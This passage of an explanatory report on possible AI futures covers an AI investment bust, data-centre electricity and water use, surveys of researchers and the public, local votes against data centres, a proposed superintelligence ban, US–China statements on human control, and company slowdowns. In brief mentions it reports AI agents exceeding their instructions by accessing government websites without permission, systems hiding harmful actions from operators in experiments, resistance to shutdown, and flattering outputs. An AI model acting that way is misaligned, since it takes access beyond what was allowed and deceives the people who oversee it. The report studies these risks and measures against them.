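This makes an economic crisis caused by an AI bust look less likely, but Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses and has important limitations in dealing with the financial system, where the danger may be greatest. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that companies increasingly finance data centres through leases, joint ventures and private loans, which can hide how much they owe. Chips also lose value quickly when better ones appear, so a lender that takes over a failed data centre may not recover its money. A fall in share prices that hurt only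 shareholders would be fairly easy to survive. If it also bankrupted lenders who had misjudged their risks, it could become a financial crisis of the kind that has historically increased votes for far-right parties.

The boom has also begun to compete with the rest of the economy for resources. American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, and spending on new factories fell by 22 per cent in a year. Carollo and colleagues found that prices had risen for goods data centres need, such as memory chips. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that AI would take a growing share of output and eventually outbid people for resources. These figures fit that prediction, but any large investment boom would have similar effects, and people can still afford what they need.

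### Electricity, emissions and water

In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total. The figure covers everything that runs in data centres, including email and video, because companies publish too little for anyone to measure AI's share precisely. Use has grown since then, given how much data-centre capacity companies have built.

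| Data centres worldwide, IEA estimates from 2025 | Amount a year | Compared with the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 415 terawatt-hours | 1.5% of electricity use |
| Carbon dioxide from that electricity | About 180 million tonnes | About 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel |
| Water, including water used to generate the electricity | About 560 billion litres | Far below 0.1% of the fresh water people withdraw |

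On these figures, data centres contribute little to the world's environmental problems, but they can still strain particular places. In Ireland they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. In a dry district, they can also use a large share of the local water.

Pueyo's concern, however, is growth. The IEA expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of almost 15 per cent a year. If that rate continued, data centres would use as much electricity by about 2055 as the whole world used in 2024. Shortages of power, chips or money would probably slow growth before then. But Pueyo's argument is about what happens if nothing slows it, so data centres' 1.5 per cent share of electricity use doesn't refute the argument.

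The share could change quickly if companies carry out their American building plans. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that they will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by 2032. At two thirds of full power, those data centres would use about 1,070 terawatt-hours a year, more than two and a half times what all the world's data centres used in 2024. Like the IEA's figure for 2030, this is a projection, and companies may cancel many of the projects. Neither figure includes the energy that AI saves elsewhere, or any rebound effect.

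### Early signs of either future

Both families of futures assume that AI will become very capable and that people will use it widely, so fast research, heavy investment and rising electricity use fit both. Some other signs should appear in only one family, or at least much earlier in one than in the other.

| Early sign | Family that expects it | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners for work AI can do | Loss of influence | Has probably begun, but the cause is uncertain |
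| Total employment falls as companies adopt AI | Loss of influence | Has not appeared in the United States |
| AI systems hide harmful actions from their operators | Loss of influence, in some versions | Seen in experiments, but not in Anthropic's four incidents |
| Users prefer assistants that leave personal decisions to them | AI in service | Approval ratings for Claude point the other way |
| Companies keep training people in skills AI already has | AI in service | Recommended, with no figures on how many do it |
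| Governments give AI emergency powers and keep it in place afterwards | Loss of influence | None of these records covers it |

The employment figures are the most reassuring, because workers keep their bargaining power as long as employers need them. But they may keep it only until companies use AI much more heavily, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for a long time before they collapse. The figures are therefore evidence that people still have time to act, and weaker evidence that no action will be needed.

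The approval ratings are the most worrying sign for optimists, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give up influence through choices that seem good at the time. But users give a thumbs-up in seconds, so the ratings show what they like at that moment, which can differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. Someone may enjoy flattery from a chatbot and still support a rule against it, just as many smokers supported bans on smoking in restaurants.

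The link between crisis and control has the least evidence. The pessimistic futures depend on governments under severe strain delegating more to AI than they can take back, but the conversations, accidents and jobs recorded so far come mostly from companies and consumers in ordinary times.

Organisations could measure directly whether people can still correct AI. A hospital or laboratory could insert known errors into an AI system's work and publish the share its staff caught. If that share fell every year while staff kept approving the work, people would be losing control, even without any accidents or job losses.

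## Surveys, votes and voluntary limits

Hospitals and laboratories probably won't publish how many of an AI system's errors their staff catch unless someone forces them to. Patients, voters or governments could force them, if they want people to stay in charge of AI and care enough to act.

### What AI researchers expect

The most quoted survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. O'Neill and colleagues report that about two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. As a group, they saw a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. In early 2026, Sarma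 and colleagues still described this as the most recent large survey of its kind.

The wording of the survey's questions made a big difference to the answers. Some respondents gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Others gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster with that cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland.

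Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes the time companies would need to adopt the machines, but for both questions respondents were told to consider only what was feasible. Perhaps people think of a test when they read "task" and of a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation". The answers were also unstable. In a survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

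Results also depend on who answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. But skill at predicting world events evidently did not carry over to AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

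Newer surveys and panels mostly ask about dates. In a smaller survey in 2024, 63 per cent of AI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within 20 years. Between 2020 and April 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2062 to 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to question the same few hundred specialists repeatedly, so that a change in the results would mean they had changed their minds. In its first results, the average specialist gave a 23 per cent chance of very rapid progress by 2030.

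All these sources now give earlier dates than they once did, and that shift is better evidence than any of the dates. They provide much less evidence about subordination. The 2023 questions combined permanent disempowerment with extinction in a single answer, and none covered a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. The 38 per cent figure shows that many researchers were alarmed, but not that they expected people to lose influence gradually.

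### What the public wants

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34 per cent across these countries were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

Later that year, about six in ten Americans told Pew that they wanted more control over how AI affects their lives. Almost three quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, and as many thought it should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. These answers suggest that many people want to use AI but keep it out of some parts of their lives.

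People give stronger answers to questions about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, polled 2,000 American adults in 2025. It found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Few people would object to waiting for proof of safety, so this question was likely to produce a large majority.

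In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred speed. But a similarly large majority thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A government that slowed its own companies while rivals continued would satisfy the first wish but work against the second.

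People also do not always act on what they tell pollsters. In an experiment at MIT, students who said they cared about privacy still gave researchers their friends' email addresses in return for pizza. Users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement. The poll answers may still have been sincere. Someone who stops using AI loses its help and changes almost nothing for anyone else, whereas a law would apply to everyone. People may therefore vote for limits that they would not impose on themselves alone.

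### Whether values are changing

Opinions about AI can change with the news. The hopeful futures depend on a slower change in what people value. The longest record of such a change comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey in 1981. From 1970, surveys he designed asked Western Europeans to choose the two most important aims for their country from a list of four:

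- maintaining order
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart classified people who chose order and prices as materialists, those who chose having a say and free speech as post-materialists, and everyone else as mixed. In 1970 materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one in the six countries surveyed. By the early 2000s the two groups were about the same size. Inglehart argued that people value most what was scarce when they were young and keep those priorities for life, so values change mainly as one generation replaces another.

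This is encouraging for optimists, because wanting more say in government decisions is close to wanting AI to stay subordinate. But the change is very slow. If adult life lasts about 60 years, newcomers replace about a sixth of adults in a decade. Even if newcomers are 30 percentage points more likely to be post-materialists than the people they replace, post-materialists' share of adults rises by only 5 points (30 / 6) in that decade, and the Metaculus forecast leaves about six years.

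If Inglehart is right that security leads people to value self-expression, an economic or ecological crisis could turn them back towards material aims just when they have to decide what AI is for. Besides giving governments a reason to rely on AI, the crisis would then weaken the change in values that was supposed to keep AI subordinate to human purposes.

Some of the evidence supports this. Inglehart and Paul Abramson (1994) found that Western Europeans became more materialist when inflation rose in the 1970s and early 1980s, and less so when it fell. All generations shifted together, but younger people remained more post-materialist than older ones. Ordinary bad economic years seem to interrupt the move toward post-materialist values without reversing it.

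Part of that pattern may come from the questionnaire, since people are more likely to choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are rising. Harold Clarke and colleagues (1999) tested this by replacing that aim with one about unemployment, and the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. With Inglehart's list, people in a country with stable prices and mass unemployment could appear to have lost interest in material things.

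The collapse of the Soviet Union had larger and more lasting effects. Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) compared 65 societies on a scale that runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. Most rich countries had moved towards self-expression. Russia, where output fell by about 40 per cent in the 1990s, had moved towards survival, as had several other former Soviet republics. It was still near that end of the scale in 2011. Poverty may not explain the whole shift, because Russians had also lost a state and an official ideology.

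Evidence is mixed on whether people care less about the environment in hard times. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched online less for "global warming" and were less likely to think it was happening. But when Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people before and during the Covid-19 pandemic, their concern about climate change had not fallen.

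The size of a crisis therefore determines how much it would set back the hopeful futures. The mild AI bust that Furman modelled looks more like one of the periods of high inflation in the 1970s than the end of the Soviet Union. An ecological breakdown that ruined harvests for a decade could be more like the Soviet case.

People who put material security first may still want to control AI. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo (2014) found that Americans who lived through a recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely, for the rest of their lives, to support redistribution. To secure their pay, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024 and won a contract that protects their jobs from full automation. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to come from people like them, whose livelihoods it threatens.

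Poorer people also do not necessarily have a narrower idea of a good life. The Global Flourishing Study, led by VanderWeele and the sociologist Byron Johnson, follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. In its first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score for flourishing and Japan the lowest. Richer countries tended to do better on financial security but worse on meaning and relationships. But people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently, and the study asks how well people's lives are going, not what they would give up for a better life. Later rounds could test the link with crisis more directly by showing how the same people's sense of meaning changes when their country's economy fails.

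### Forty votes against data centres

Material worries have already led American voters to restrict the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review such developments more closely.

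| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a complete ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for instance on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning or other decisions that would have helped developers | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 |

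Voters on data center measures worried about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control as another concern. Few people seem to have cast these votes in order to keep superintelligence subordinate to humans.

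The result also exaggerates how united Americans are. Measures like these usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. A national poll in September 2025, cited by Fortune (2025), found that 44 per cent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. Opposition is widespread in Ohio, though, where 71 per cent of people polled in October 2026 supported a temporary ban on new data centres, Trapnell reports.

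The votes show that people can refuse a rich industry even when it offers them jobs and tax revenue, so competition between towns does not always favour the developer. But a company that one town rejects can build in another. Local bans therefore limit where compute goes, and would limit the total only if so many places refused that suitable land and electricity became scarce.

### A proposed national ban

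Companies could not avoid a national limit by moving to the next town. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

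In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition is much broader than the usual one because it includes AI that only matches people. A ban based on it would cover almost all advanced AI, and prosecutors might argue that it already covered some models on sale. Such a law would keep AI subordinate mainly by keeping it weak, and people would lose many of AI's benefits.

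The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). President Donald Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. They are a small, self-selected group, but their support makes sense given the competition between companies. An engineer who thinks her company is moving too fast achieves little by resigning if someone else takes her place, but a law would slow both her employer and its American rivals.

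The bill would not slow Chinese companies. It would set an American policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but it could not make China agree.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to discuss the subject. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the summit, Xi Jinping told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

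Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The Chinese version covers all AI rather than only military decisions, but it contains no specific duty like the one Bessent described.

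*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. A person can also be involved in a decision without having time to judge it. An officer who has ten minutes to approve 200 targets has three seconds for each, and would be in the same position as the minister with her hospital budget.

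In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easier to keep, because such a decision is rare and both countries already reserved it for their leaders. Armies want AI in ordinary combat because it is faster than people, so a country that kept human judgement there would be at a disadvantage if its enemy did not. An agreement that either side could secretly ignore does little to remove the fear of falling behind in this way.

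Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The talks are therefore good evidence that both leaders find it useful to endorse human control, but much weaker evidence that either would accept inspections or give up a military advantage to preserve it.

### Companies that slow down by choice

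Companies can slow down without waiting for governments, and two did so in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

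The training pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). People noticed that AI was misbehaving and stopped work until they had added safeguards, which is the kind of correction that subordination requires. But the pause lasted only eleven days, so it is little evidence of whether the company would stay paused for a year while a rival overtook it.

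Anthropic slowed down without being prompted by an incident. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work and kept selling its existing models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

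Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic could afford the delay. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

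The delay probably does much less to slow AI itself. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its research continues, and it can apply whatever researchers discover in the meantime to that run.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these measures too.

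| Measure | Median delay, according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waits for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waits from January 2027, even for small improvements | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

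These estimates are very uncertain, and the group's models have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up research. The comparison between measures is more useful than the exact numbers. A repeated wait achieves more than a single delay because it slows the cycle in which each AI model helps build the next.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might reach the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

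Amodei, Häggström and Lifland disagree mainly about whether stopping is possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. The Shenzhen talks do not settle this, because neither government has yet offered to slow down if the other does.

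By calling for legislation, Amodei concedes that voluntary limits are not enough. He wants a government agency to be able to block dangerous models, and he wants every leading company to host independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. A binding rule would also let cautious companies slow down without losing ground to domestic rivals.

He also thinks competition can spread caution. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers who are hard to replace can make their employers more careful, much as the dockworkers did. But researchers will lose this influence if companies rely on AI agents instead.
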